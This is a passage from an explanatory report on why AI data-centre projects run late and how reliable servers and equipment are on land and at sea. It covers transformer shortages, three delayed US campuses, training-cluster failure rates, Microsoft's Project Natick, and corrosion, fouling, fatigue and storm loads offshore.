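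Even a complete factory with trained staff depends on a few suppliers of key parts. One such part is the bushing, an insulated fitting that carries current through the steel wall of a transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for one type, used with the device that adjusts the transformer's voltage. If transformer makers are all waiting for that bushing, another assembly hall won't increase their output. In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, a bushing manufacturer with some orders and supply agreements that run into the next decade, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance*. The purchase gives GE Vernova more control over its own supply but doesn't by itself increase bushing production.

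The scarce parts in gas turbines are the rotor forgings and the blades that sit in the hottest gas, according to Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*. The blades need nickel alloys that other industries also want. Making more of one product can also mean making less of another. Turbines are scarce too, but Siemens Energy is converting a gas turbine plant to make large transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*.

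### Moving heavy equipment

A large power transformer commonly weighs between 100 and 400 tonnes, far more than an ordinary lorry can carry. It usually travels by ship or on a special railway wagon, and covers the last stretch on a trailer with dozens of axles. To save weight, the manufacturer removes the bushings and drains the insulating oil. Crews at the site put both back and test the transformer again before they connect it.

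Moving a transformer to the site takes weeks, but engineers first have to check every bridge on the route, and road authorities have to issue permits. Transport adds little to the schedule if the developer arranges this while the factory is still building the transformer. Discovering at the last moment that a bridge is too weak can delay the whole project. A port or railway near the site reduces this risk.

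### Three late projects

Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed three American delays from company statements, permits and satellite images. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne is building a 300 MW campus for Nebius, a company that rents out AI computers. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States. It planned to use prefabricated parts to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. The targets it published in March 2025 were slightly less ambitious, with 50 MW due six months later, in September.

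| Capacity | Target in March 2025 | What happened, on SemiAnalysis's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 MW | July 2025 | ready around October 2025 |
| First 50 MW | September 2025 | ready in January or February 2026 |
| First 100 MW | end of 2025 | about 25 MW running in mid-December |

In June 2025 DataOne acknowledged a delay and moved the first delivery to August. One of its executives said late equipment accounted for about two months of the delay. In September he said the 50 MW building was about to be ready, but satellite images from that month show only enough chillers for half of it being installed on the roof. On 15 December, workers were still installing the second half.

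The first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast. Late deliveries delayed the start of electrical and cooling installation, which determined the finish date. The shell went up quickly, and building it faster would not have brought that date forward.

The schedule change at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, is harder to attribute to one step. The company was preparing the site for CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI computers. In its results for the third quarter of 2024, Core Scientific said it planned to begin deliveries to CoreWeave by the middle of 2025. A quarter later, it added 70 MW to the plan for Denton and reported permitting problems. It also had to redesign part of the infrastructure because of changes to the GB200, a module containing Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Its new plan promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of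 2025.

In its report for the second quarter of 2025, Core Scientific blamed further delays on weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed, but they offer no proof. After a satellite image from 29 October showed several buildings without chillers, they concluded that the company would miss its year-end target.

Cooling was the last visible step at Denton, as in New Jersey. But chillers stand on roofs, where they show up in satellite images, and switchgear missing from inside a building would not. Using these images to explain delays therefore probably attributes too many of them to cooling. At Denton, the permits and the redesign had already taken up time before the cooling work could begin.

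The most serious of the three delays is in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing a campus there for Oracle, as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. The public schedule had construction starting at the end of 2025 and operations a year later. The campus was to generate all its own electricity from gas, so it needed permits for two power plants and a new pipeline to supply them.

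| Date | Power plants | Gas pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | | Contract promises gas by 15 August 2026 |
| 17 November 2025 | State receives applications for two turbine plants | |
| December 2025 | State objects that both plants could exceed an emissions threshold | |
| 22–29 January 2026 | State accepts the applications as complete | Pipeline company Transwestern asks the federal regulator for fast approval |
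| 20 March 2026 | | State refuses a route across its land |
| 23 March 2026 | State moves its decision from April to July and orders a public hearing | |
| 13 April 2026 | | Regulator's staff object that a historic preservation clearance is missing |
| 27 April 2026 | Oracle withdraws the turbines and applies for fuel cells | |
| 13–15 May 2026 | | Deadline for the clearance passes, and the regulator opens a full review |

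Switching to fuel cells dealt with the emissions problem. The two turbine plants could have emitted up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, against a threshold of 250 tons each, while the fuel cells would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells run on the same gas. The pipeline was to carry 400,000 dekatherms a day, equivalent to a continuous supply of about 4.9 GW. At 50% efficiency, generators would turn that into roughly 2.4 GW of electricity, far more than a few lorryloads of fuel could provide.

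This project therefore depends on approval of the pipeline. Transwestern has told the regulator under oath that no workable alternative route exists, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029. On 10 June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. The 2029 date is one firm's forecast and could be too pessimistic if the review goes quickly. Oracle's date is harder to believe, because the pipeline has neither a federal permit nor permission to cross state land.

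### What made the fast builds fast

xAI's 122 days for Colossus, by the company's own count, look impossible beside these projects. But xAI started with a building. It converted an existing industrial site in Memphis, Tennessee, so the time is best compared with the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes between a finished roof and first operation. On that comparison, xAI saved about four weeks. It also brought in mobile gas turbines to supply power before the grid connection could carry the full load. And the 122 days cover only the first phase, to which xAI later added more processors.

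Other companies can also convert buildings, but the building needs strong floors, space for cooling equipment and a good power supply nearby. Mobile turbines require a gas connection and usually an air permit. A developer that has all of these can save the time needed to build a shell, but it still has to obtain the chips and electrical equipment.

Epoch AI found that whole campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. A campus reaches that level when it can draw one gigawatt in total, even if much of it is unfinished. Cooling and other overheads use part of that power, leaving about 770 MW for the computers.

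These figures are partly forecasts. The shortest time, 12 months, was xAI's projection for its second site, Colossus 2. When Epoch AI published the range in November 2025, five campuses were still below one gigawatt, and it expected them to pass that level between January and July 2026. Epoch AI also infers power from the size of the cooling equipment, and the real cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice Epoch AI's estimate. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it could check them against a known cooling capacity.

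If xAI's projection was right, Colossus 2 took about as long to reach one gigawatt as DataOne took to deliver 50 MW. A project twenty times larger needs twenty times the equipment and many more workers, but it need not take twenty times as long, because crews can work on many halls at once. xAI had the money for the extra equipment and workers.

Opening in phases also makes large projects look quicker. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus to open its first phase in March 2026 and to be complete 18 months later, in September 2027. Any developer can do this if each building has its own power and cooling. The customer gets some computing capacity much earlier, but the last building isn't ready any sooner.

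### Ways around a shortage

The simplest way to deal with a long lead time is to order early. The largest cloud companies now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Global Data Center Hub reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Ordering early takes the turbine off the critical path, but the buyer must pay before the project has a customer. Deposits of 10–15% are now normal for on-site power systems. Smaller companies often can't afford that, and a buyer whose plans change may end up with equipment of the wrong size or voltage.

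Developers who can't get large turbines sometimes use many small ones. One of the two New Mexico plants would have had 34, from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase". Designing for two models lets the developer buy whichever is available, but engineers then have to prepare connections and controls for both. The New Mexico applications also show that many small turbines can have the same permitting problem as a few large ones, because the regulator adds up their emissions.

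Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit little nitrogen oxide. Using them avoids the wait for turbines, but Oracle's plan now depends on the output of one manufacturer, Bloom Energy, as well as on the pipeline.

Developers that generate power on site avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they still need electrical equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines supply problems for grid-connected projects, on-site power plants and temporary off-grid power. An off-grid developer may have to wait for a generator step-up transformer, which took 16 weeks longer than an ordinary large transformer in Wood Mackenzie's survey.

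Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory, where workers assemble power or cooling equipment into large units that need only a few connections on arrival. This helps where skilled workers are scarce, as in Abilene, Texas, where companies have had to pay inflated wages and house workers on site. But a prefabricated unit can't leave the factory until its last component has arrived, and designers have to settle its details earlier than for work done on site. DataOne used prefabrication extensively, but late suppliers still delayed it.

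Some developers buy from manufacturers they would once have avoided. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. Buying from such manufacturers can shorten the wait for equipment considerably, but tariffs or new trade rules could cut off the supply of equipment or spare parts. American law already discourages the use of Chinese-linked transformers in energy projects that rely on federal tax credits.

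Some developers use refurbished transformers until new ones arrive. This avoids the factory queue, but the supply of usable old units is limited, and electricity companies also need replacements. More than half of the distribution transformers in the United States are past their expected service life.

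## Component failure and repair

A data centre that has passed commissioning still delivers less computing capacity than its owner installed. At any moment some servers are broken, a few are held as spares, and many healthy ones may be idle because they share a computing job with a broken one. On land, technicians keep the loss small by replacing parts every day. At sea, a repair may require a boat and calm weather, or raising a whole module, so the loss can build up for years.

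### Failure rates and repair times

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time of a component or system between one failure and the next. An MTBF of 20 years doesn't mean that a server will last 20 years. It means that about 50 out of 1,000 such servers fail each year. Availability, the share of time that something works, also depends on how long it stays broken:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{repair time}}$$

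A server with a mean time between failures of 20 years and a repair time of one day is available 99.99% of the time. If a boat visits only once a year, a failed server stays down for six months on average, and availability falls to 20 / 20.5, or 97.6%.

Finding a faulty part often takes longer than replacing it. A machine in a large data centre has more than 100 replaceable units, any of which could be at fault, according to *HardwareDx* (2026), a paper on automated diagnosis. More than 10% of the incidents described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) produced no clear error. In one, engineers needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

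Failure rates also change with age. Some parts have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, and these cause early-life failures in the first weeks or months. The rate then usually drops and stays fairly steady until parts begin to wear out. Operators run new machines hard before handing them over so that defective parts fail early, which lengthens commissioning. If each of 100 parts in a machine had a 99.9% chance of being sound, only about 90% of machines would work at first. In a hall of 5,000 machines, technicians would have to repair nearly 500 before the customer could use the whole hall.

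New types of hardware bring problems that operators have to learn to handle. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced AI processors. The longest run of a large job before it failed rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, which the paper credits to better automatic fault handling. Each figure is the single longest run in that month, so luck affects it, and the figure fell back to 26 hours in May.

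### Why large training jobs stop so often

The thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI processor) that train a large model exchange results at every step, so if one stops, the others have to wait. The job then usually restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and loses the work done since. If a job depends on N parts that fail independently and have the same MTBF,

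$$\text{MTBF of the job} = \frac{\text{MTBF of one part}}{N}$$

*MCCL* (2026) gives an example using network links. Even if each link has a mean time between failures of five years, or 43,800 hours, a system with 100,000 links would have one fail about every 26 minutes.

The best-known measurements come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unplanned, an average of about one every three hours.

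| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| The GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 8% |
| All other causes | 78 | 19% |

The shares follow from the counts. The paper itself prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its own figure of 148.

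Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software detected most faults and restarted the job. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. That count probably covers only interventions to rescue the job. Technicians would still have had to repair the servers that the software had taken out of service.

Newer hardware seems to fail about as often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in late 2025 on the Korean company's cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which belong to the Blackwell generation. That is one failure every 3.2 days. Meta's rate scaled down to 504 GPUs would be one every 4.2 days, but with only 17 failures the difference could be chance. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for over half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, so a few faulty servers can cause much of the disruption.

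The 1/N rule is less reliable for comparing clusters built from different equipment. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The Llama 3 job had 16 times as many GPUs but failed only three times as often.

Lablup's servers contain eight GPUs each, like most of the previous generation. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack so tightly that they can work almost as a single machine. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that the system was unreliable and that its backplane, the panel of connections at the back of the rack, caused downtime. The system was still new in August 2025, when this was published, and operators may have solved some of the problems since. But a fault in a connection shared by 72 GPUs can affect far more computing than a fault inside a server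 with eight. Lablup notes that little operational evidence from large training clusters is public, and there is even less for these racks.

At 100,000 GPUs, restarting becomes as serious a problem as the failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience at this scale. Meta's regular job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3 if its servers held eight GPUs each. At the improved rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 50 minutes. The paper gives a figure of 18 minutes, which it calls an estimate in one place and production data in another. If 18 minutes is right, something besides the number of GPUs made the larger job less reliable.

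Each restart took about 10 minutes, partly because the time to reconnect all the GPUs grew from 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds at 98,000. That left 8 minutes of training in every 18, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Meta divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue training. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent on useful work from 44% to 80%.

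Loading the checkpoint may be a small part of the delay. In one restart measured in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed training step.

A part can also slow a job down without stopping it. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow components affected 59% of jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. Such faults are harder to find because the slow part may never report an error.

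Component failures disrupt inference less than they disrupt training. Servers that answer separate queries don't have to wait for one another, so losing one server in a hundred reduces output by about 1%. A node at sea that only does inference can therefore tolerate far more broken servers than one taking part in a large training job.

### Fail in place

Fail in place means leaving broken components where they are and running the system on the rest. The idea is older than the AI boom. *Modelling Resilience in Cloud-Scale Data Centres* (2011) describes operators who replace failed parts only occasionally, perhaps a whole rack at once after several of its servers have failed. The software sends work to the healthy servers, so nobody has to make a special trip for one machine.

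Suppose a sealed node starts with 1,000 servers that fail at a constant rate of 5% a year. After five years without repair, the share still working is

$$e^{-0.05 \times 5} = e^{-0.25} \approx 78\%.$$

The node has lost 220 servers by then, but many of them worked for several years before failing, so its average capacity over the five years is 88%. If a customer needs 1,000 working servers on the last day, the operator has to install about 1,280 at the start. The spare servers cost money, take up room and contain chips that could be used elsewhere.

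Real failure rates aren't constant. *Carbon and Reliability-Aware Computing for Heterogeneous Data Centers* (2025) allows for wear with the Weibull formula:

$$\text{share surviving to time } t = e^{-(t/\psi)^{\beta}}$$

Here ψ sets the time scale and β how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when β is 1, falls with age when β is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The servers in this table all reach five years with 78% surviving, but the two groups get there differently:

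| Age | Constant failure rate (β = 1) | Strong wear (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 98% |
| 5 years | 78% | 78% |
| 7 years | 70% | 50% |

An operator who looked only at the first two years would prefer the servers that wear out.

Spare servers also do nothing for the parts that all of them share. If a node has one cooling pump and it stops, every server has to shut down, including the spares. The same happens if the only generator fails or a seal lets in water. Suppose each of these parts is exactly as reliable as a server, with a 78% chance of lasting five years, and that the failures are independent:

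| Shared parts in each node | Nodes still running after 5 years | Original servers usable across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None that can fail | 100% | 78% |
| One pump | 78% | 61% |
| One pump, one seal, one generator | 47% | 37% |
| Two pumps, one seal, one generator | 58% | 45% |
| Two of each, either one sufficient | 86% | 67% |

Duplicating only the pump helps a little, because a failed seal or generator can still stop the node. Duplicating every component may also help less than the table suggests, because two pumps from the same factory can have the same defect and one leak can reach both.

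*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) deals with computers in space, where repair is harder still, but its measure of lost capacity works equally well at sea:

$$\text{share of capacity lost} \approx \frac{\text{sum of (failures per year} \times \text{power lost} \times \text{hours lost)}}{\text{total power} \times 8{,}760}$$

There are 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose a node has 100 servers that all depend on one pump, and every part fails at the same rate and waits equally long for repair. The pump fails one-hundredth as often as the servers do in total, but each pump failure shuts down all 100 servers instead of one. Pump failures therefore cause as much lost capacity as all the servers' own failures combined.

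The orbital design gives every computing node its own power and cooling so that a fault in one can't spread to the others. A fleet of many small nodes limits the damage from any single failure in the same way, but it also needs more pumps, seals and generators in total, so it will have broken nodes more often.

### Project Natick

Microsoft tested fail in place on the seabed with Project Natick. The first vessel, with a single rack of servers, spent 105 days off California in 2015. Its successor, Northern Isles, was a steel cylinder 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, about the size of a shipping container. It held 12 racks with 864 of Microsoft's standard servers and 27.6 petabytes of disk storage, drawing 240 kW in total. The vessel was filled with dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure instead of air, and seawater piped through heat exchangers carried the heat away. A cable connected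 it to the Orkney power grid.

Microsoft began planning its prototype undersea data centre in September 2015, according to its timeline. It chose the French shipbuilder Naval Group to lead the work in November 2016. Naval Group finished the design in October 2017 and the vessel in May 2018, and a barge lowered it 117 feet (36 metres) to the seabed on 1 June. Microsoft says such a data centre can go from the factory into operation in less than 90 days. That might be possible for copies of a finished design, but the prototype took almost three years from the start of planning, including about eight months after the design was complete.

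Northern Isles could in principle have run for up to five years without maintenance. Microsoft retrieved it on 9 July 2020, after 25 months. Lowering and raising it each took a full day and needed unusually calm seas. Few servers failed while it was underwater, and Microsoft took those offline rather than repairing them.

Microsoft's pages say that servers in the vessel failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land, but don't give the counts. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, in the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics, provides them:

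| | Under water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers compared | 855 | 135 |
| Failures | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Failure rate per year | 0.3% | 2.9% |

Neither Microsoft nor DCD explains why this comparison leaves out nine of the 864 servers in the vessel. The "eight times" figure is also rough, because it is based on only 14 failures in total. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 24, so the servers under water very probably failed at a lower rate.

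Microsoft's team thought the main reasons were the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people to knock against equipment. DCD reports that the company also cited the steady temperature outside the vessel. The trial changed all three at once, so the failure counts can't be used to work out how much each contributed. Only the steady sea temperature depends on being at sea, since an operator could fill a locked room on land with nitrogen. Microsoft hoped to apply what it learned to data centres on land.

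By 2024 Project Natick was no longer active. "My team worked on it, and it worked," Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data centre operations, told DCD, adding that she wasn't building subsea data centres anywhere. She gave no clear reason for stopping, saying only that the company's research had become "very focused". Outsiders have suggested that it stopped because the servers were too hard to reach. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* pointed out that technicians already complain about servicing servers in tanks of cooling liquid on land. This is plausible, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it, and the project's leader had earlier dismissed the concern.

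### From ordinary servers to AI accelerators

Natick showed that ordinary servers can run unattended on the seabed for two years with few failures. It is much weaker evidence about AI hardware because the vessel contained no GPUs, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Each Natick server drew about 280 watts. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need around 150 MW with their supporting equipment, or 12 kW for every eight GPUs, over 40 times the draw of one Natick server. Using more power in a small space makes the parts hotter and the system more dependent on its pumps.

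GPUs and their memory caused more than half of Llama 3's interruptions, and Natick had neither. Llama 3 had about 1.4 unexpected interruptions per server per year, but a restart could clear many of these, so they don't all count as dead servers. The relevant rate for a sealed node is how often a fault requires physical access to the hardware.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) offers a rough guide. It cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. If every one of those failures permanently removed a server, few would remain after five years:

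| Constant failure rate | Servers left after 5 years without repair |
|---|---|
| 0.3% a year (Natick, under water) | 98% |
| 2.9% a year (Natick, on land) | 87% |
| 5% a year (the example above) | 78% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 30% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high end) | 5% |

The IBM rows are too pessimistic, since some of those failures wouldn't have been permanent. A sealed nitrogen atmosphere might also protect GPUs. If it reduced IBM's rates by the full factor of eight, 69–86% of the servers would survive, which would probably be enough for an inference node. But Natick doesn't justify assuming that factor, because nitrogen doesn't prevent every fault. For example, Teague and colleagues note that it doesn't reduce failures in the optical links between servers. The usual fix is to unplug and reconnect a connector, or to clean dust off a fibre. They conclude that training a very large model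 under water would need either difficult maintenance or a great many spare connections.

Natick's workload could also tolerate server failures, because it consisted mostly of separate tasks and a dead server would stop only its own share of the work. At least 18 groups inside Microsoft used the servers, which later helped with research on COVID-19 vaccines.

Even a node that never broke down would become commercially outdated. Teague and colleagues count a new GPU generation every 12 to 18 months, so three to five would appear during a five-year deployment. Operators can replace racks one at a time on land, but at sea they have to retrieve the sealed module first. Until then, the old chips keep using power that newer ones could use to do more computing. Operators could choose shorter deployments, but then each module would spend more of its life in port.

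### Endurance tests and accelerated ageing

To show that a node can run for five years, a company has to run one for five years. Testing many nodes at once gives a better estimate of the failure rate, but it doesn't show how nodes fail after the test period. Natick accumulated about 1,800 server-years under water, but none of its servers was there for more than 25 months. The trial therefore couldn't show what happens in years three to five of the planned deployment.

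A short test of many pumps can miss failures caused by wear. To be 95% confident that a pump's failure rate is below 5% a year, engineers need about 60 pump-years without a failure, assuming the rate is constant. They could run 60 pumps for one year or 12 pumps for five. Under that assumption both tests give the same confidence, but only the five-year test would reveal a bearing that wears out in the fourth year.

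Accelerated ageing tests can shorten the wait where engineers understand how a part fails and know how to speed it up without changing it. Heat is the most common method. Many chemical changes inside electronics follow the Arrhenius equation:

$$\text{acceleration} = e^{\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)}$$

E is the energy needed to start the reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant, and both temperatures are in kelvin. For a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, raising a chip from 55°C to 125°C speeds up ageing about 78 times, so a little over three weeks in an oven simulates five years of use. The result depends heavily on E. If E were 0.5 electronvolts, ageing would speed up only 22 times, and the same three weeks would simulate less than a year and a half.

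| Fault | How engineers speed it up | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing of chips, capacitors and insulation | High temperature | A wrong value for E |
| Cracks in soldered joints | Rapid heating and cooling | Extreme temperatures that crack sound joints |
| Damage from damp air inside a housing | Heat and humidity together | Chemistry that differs from real use |
| Metal fatigue | Stronger or faster vibration | Loads that break the part in a different way |
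| Wear in a valve or switch that rarely moves | Operating it continuously | Missing damage from long periods of standing still |

Testing a cooling pump that already runs day and night can't be shortened by cutting out idle time, and running the pump faster may overheat bearings that would have been fine at normal speed. Heating rubber seals in an oven to age them faster can harden or soften them in ways that cold water never would. Laboratory tests also often miss faults that arise when several parts interact. Lablup's partners found a storage problem that appeared with about 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. At sea, corrosion, marine growth and storms can act on the same part together.

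The usual compromise is to run accelerated tests on individual parts, put a complete node in the water, and start building more before the long test ends. This saves time if the design is sound. If it isn't, the company may have to retrieve every node with the same fault and may also have to restart the test. For example, if a two-year sea trial reveals a bad seal in month 18 and engineers spend six months redesigning it, a new two-year trial of the replacement would end four years after the first trial began.

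## What the sea does to machinery and schedules

Salt water corrodes metal, marine organisms grow on it, waves bend it millions of times a year, and storms load it far more heavily than ordinary waves do. Engineers know how to deal with this from ships, oil platforms and wind farms. But most remedies require crews to return to inspect, clean or repaint, and boats can only bring crews out in calm weather.

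### Salt corrosion

Steel corrodes in seawater because iron dissolves at some points on its surface while oxygen reacts at others, and the salt water carries current between them. This happens fastest in the splash zone, the band that waves wet again and again. Splashing supplies plenty of oxygen and salt and destroys any protective film on the metal. Materials Performance's *Corrosion Impact of Offshore Platforms Structures and Vessels* (2020) gives rates for carbon steel off Trinidad:

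| Position of the steel | Thickness lost per year |
|---|---|
| In air, about 13 m above the sea | 0.4 mm |
| In air, close to the sea | 0.7 mm |
| Splash zone | 0.95 mm |
| Permanently under water | 0.35 mm |
| Buried in undisturbed seabed | 0.03 mm |

In five years, bare steel there would lose almost 5 mm in the splash zone and less than 2 mm under water. Rates differ a lot between sites and tests. *Profiling corrosion rates for offshore wind turbines with depth* reports 0.83 mm a year for steel below the tidal zone in the North Sea, but that experiment lasted only 111 days. New steel usually corrodes fastest before a layer of rust builds up, so the rate would probably have fallen in a longer test.

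Engineers usually protect underwater steel from corrosion with cathodic protection. They attach blocks of zinc or aluminium that corrode instead of the steel, or feed a small current into the structure. *Offshore Weathering Campaign on a North Sea Wind Farm Part One* (Ebell, Tannert and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does little for steel that is wet only part of the time, because the current needs water to carry it. In the splash zone, builders rely on paint and often add extra steel. The design standard the paper cites assumes that steel loses at least 0.3 mm of thickness a year in cool water and 0.4 mm in warm water. At 0.3 mm a year, a structure meant to last 25 years needs 7.5 mm of spare thickness.

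Paint on the first offshore wind turbines shows that 20 years of protection is possible. Repairing the paint at sea is difficult because salt and damp can spoil the fresh coat. Ebell and colleagues also warn that tests in climate chambers can't reliably replace exposure at sea, so proving a new type of coating takes a long time.

A thick hull can lose a few millimetres of steel more safely than a bolt can. Materials Performance describes screws on an offshore valve whose heads broke off after six years. Their zinc coating had flaked, and the corrosion that followed released hydrogen, which made the steel brittle. In another case, seawater trapped under the upholstery of an aluminium crew boat corroded pits through the hull.

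### Marine growth

Bacteria settle on any surface in the sea and form a slimy film, on which algae, barnacles and tubeworms then grow. Picano and Niyato cite a finding that a film only 1 mm thick can halve the efficiency of a heat exchanger. The heat an exchanger removes is

$$Q = U \times A \times \Delta T$$

where U measures how easily heat passes through the wall, A is the wall's area and ΔT is the temperature difference between the coolant and the sea. If growth halves U, the designer needs twice the area, or the coolant has to run twice as far above the sea's temperature. Coolant that was 10°C warmer than the sea would have to be 20°C warmer, and the chips would run hotter too.

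Designers therefore make heat exchangers larger than they would need to be if they stayed clean. On land, the extra area has to compensate for fouling only until the next cleaning, but on a sealed node it may have to do so for the whole deployment.

Berger and Berger tested ways to stop seawater from fouling simulated heat exchangers off Hawaii. Brushing removed most of the growth, but a stubborn film built up over two years. Sending sponge rubber balls through the tubes every day removed only the loose top layer. Of three chlorine doses, each added for an hour a day, only the highest, 0.10 milligrams per litre, kept the film within the acceptable limit for a year. A node could carry equipment to make chlorine from seawater, but that equipment would also have to work for years without repair.

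Marine growth makes a structure heavier and wider, so waves push on it harder. Even in the cool North Sea, it can reduce the minimum tension in mooring lines by up to 62%, according to *Inspection and maintenance of industrial infrastructure with autonomous underwater robots*. A line that goes slack can then snap tight and break. Oil companies clean their platforms periodically, while wind farm builders often make the foundations stronger from the start. Drifting nodes have no mooring lines, but growth would slow a vessel like Panthalassa's, which relies on the shape of its hull to move.

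### Metal fatigue

A metal part can break under a load it has already carried a million times, because each cycle lengthens a tiny crack. If a wave passes every 8 seconds, about 3.9 million pass in a year. *Lessons Learned* (Jenne, Panzarella and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of 4–5 million cycles a year for some parts of a wave-energy device. The team built a small one at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory as practice before a five-day competition, and many of the off-the-shelf parts they considered were designed for 20,000 to 200,000 cycles. With a wave every 8 seconds, those parts would reach their design life in two to 19 days. A node that stays at sea for five years needs parts that can survive about 20 million cycles.

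For welded steel, engineers commonly assume that the number of cycles to failure falls with the cube of the stress:

$$N = \frac{C}{S^{3}}$$

The number of stress cycles a joint can survive is N = C/S³, where S is the range of stress in each cycle and C is a constant for the type of joint. Doubling the stress cuts the joint's life to an eighth, so an hour of storm at twice the usual stress does as much damage as eight ordinary hours. Thicker steel that reduces the stress by 20% almost doubles the joint's life.

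Corrosion makes fatigue worse. *Fatigue life assessment of offshore wind support* (Shamir, 2023) describes how corrosion pits concentrate stress and can start cracks. A hull that passes a fatigue test in dry air may therefore fail much sooner at sea.

### Wave power and storms

Sailors and engineers describe the roughness of the sea by its significant wave height, the average height of the highest third of the waves. In deep water, the energy under each square metre of surface is ρgH²/16, where ρ is the density of seawater, g the acceleration due to gravity and H the significant wave height in metres. This energy travels at a speed of gT/4π, where T is the energy period, an average time between waves that gives more weight to those carrying the most energy. Multiplying the two gives the power that crosses each metre of wave front:

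$$P = \frac{\rho g^2}{64\pi} H^2 T \approx 0.49\, H^2 T \ \text{kilowatts per metre}$$

| Sea | H | T | Power per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 1 m | 6 s | 3 kW |
| Good for generating | 3 m | 8 s | 35 kW |
| Severe storm | 12 m | 14 s | about 990 kW |

The structure has to survive a storm with about 28 times the power it normally harvests. Its owner has to pay for enough steel to withstand that storm, even though the income comes from normal sea conditions of 35 kW.

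Drag on a small fixed object would be about five times as high in this storm, not 28 times, because drag depends on the square of the water's speed, which is about 2.3 times as high near the surface. A breaking wave can exert much more force than that. The largest wave in a three-hour storm is typically almost twice the significant height, so a sea with a significant height of 12 m can produce a wave of more than 20 m.

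The Scottish company Mocean Energy ran its wave-powered unit in waves as high as 40 feet (12 m), according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters*. If that was the height of the largest single wave, the significant height was probably 6 to 7 m, and conditions were much milder than in the storm in the table.

A designer can also reduce the load instead of resisting it. Mocean's unit is a raft with a hinge in the middle. Founder Cameron McNatt tells Trauthwein in *Mocean Energy Aims to Create an Offshore Renewable Microgrid* that its bow always stays submerged, so large waves wash over it, and that it has no special storm mode that could fail to switch on. Energy Voice reports that the company filmed the unit during Storm Babet, the 2023 storm that tore a North Sea drilling rig from four of its eight anchors. Some fish farms in typhoon areas sink to the seabed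 until the storm has passed, which only works in shallow water.

### Waiting for calm weather

Work at sea needs a weather window, an unbroken period calm enough for the whole job. Missing one can turn a small delay into a long one. In early 2022 a courier delivered the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's device three days late because of bad weather. The team missed its window, went home and came back a few weeks later to install it.

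Picano and Niyato give access rates from a study of one North Sea wind farm site:

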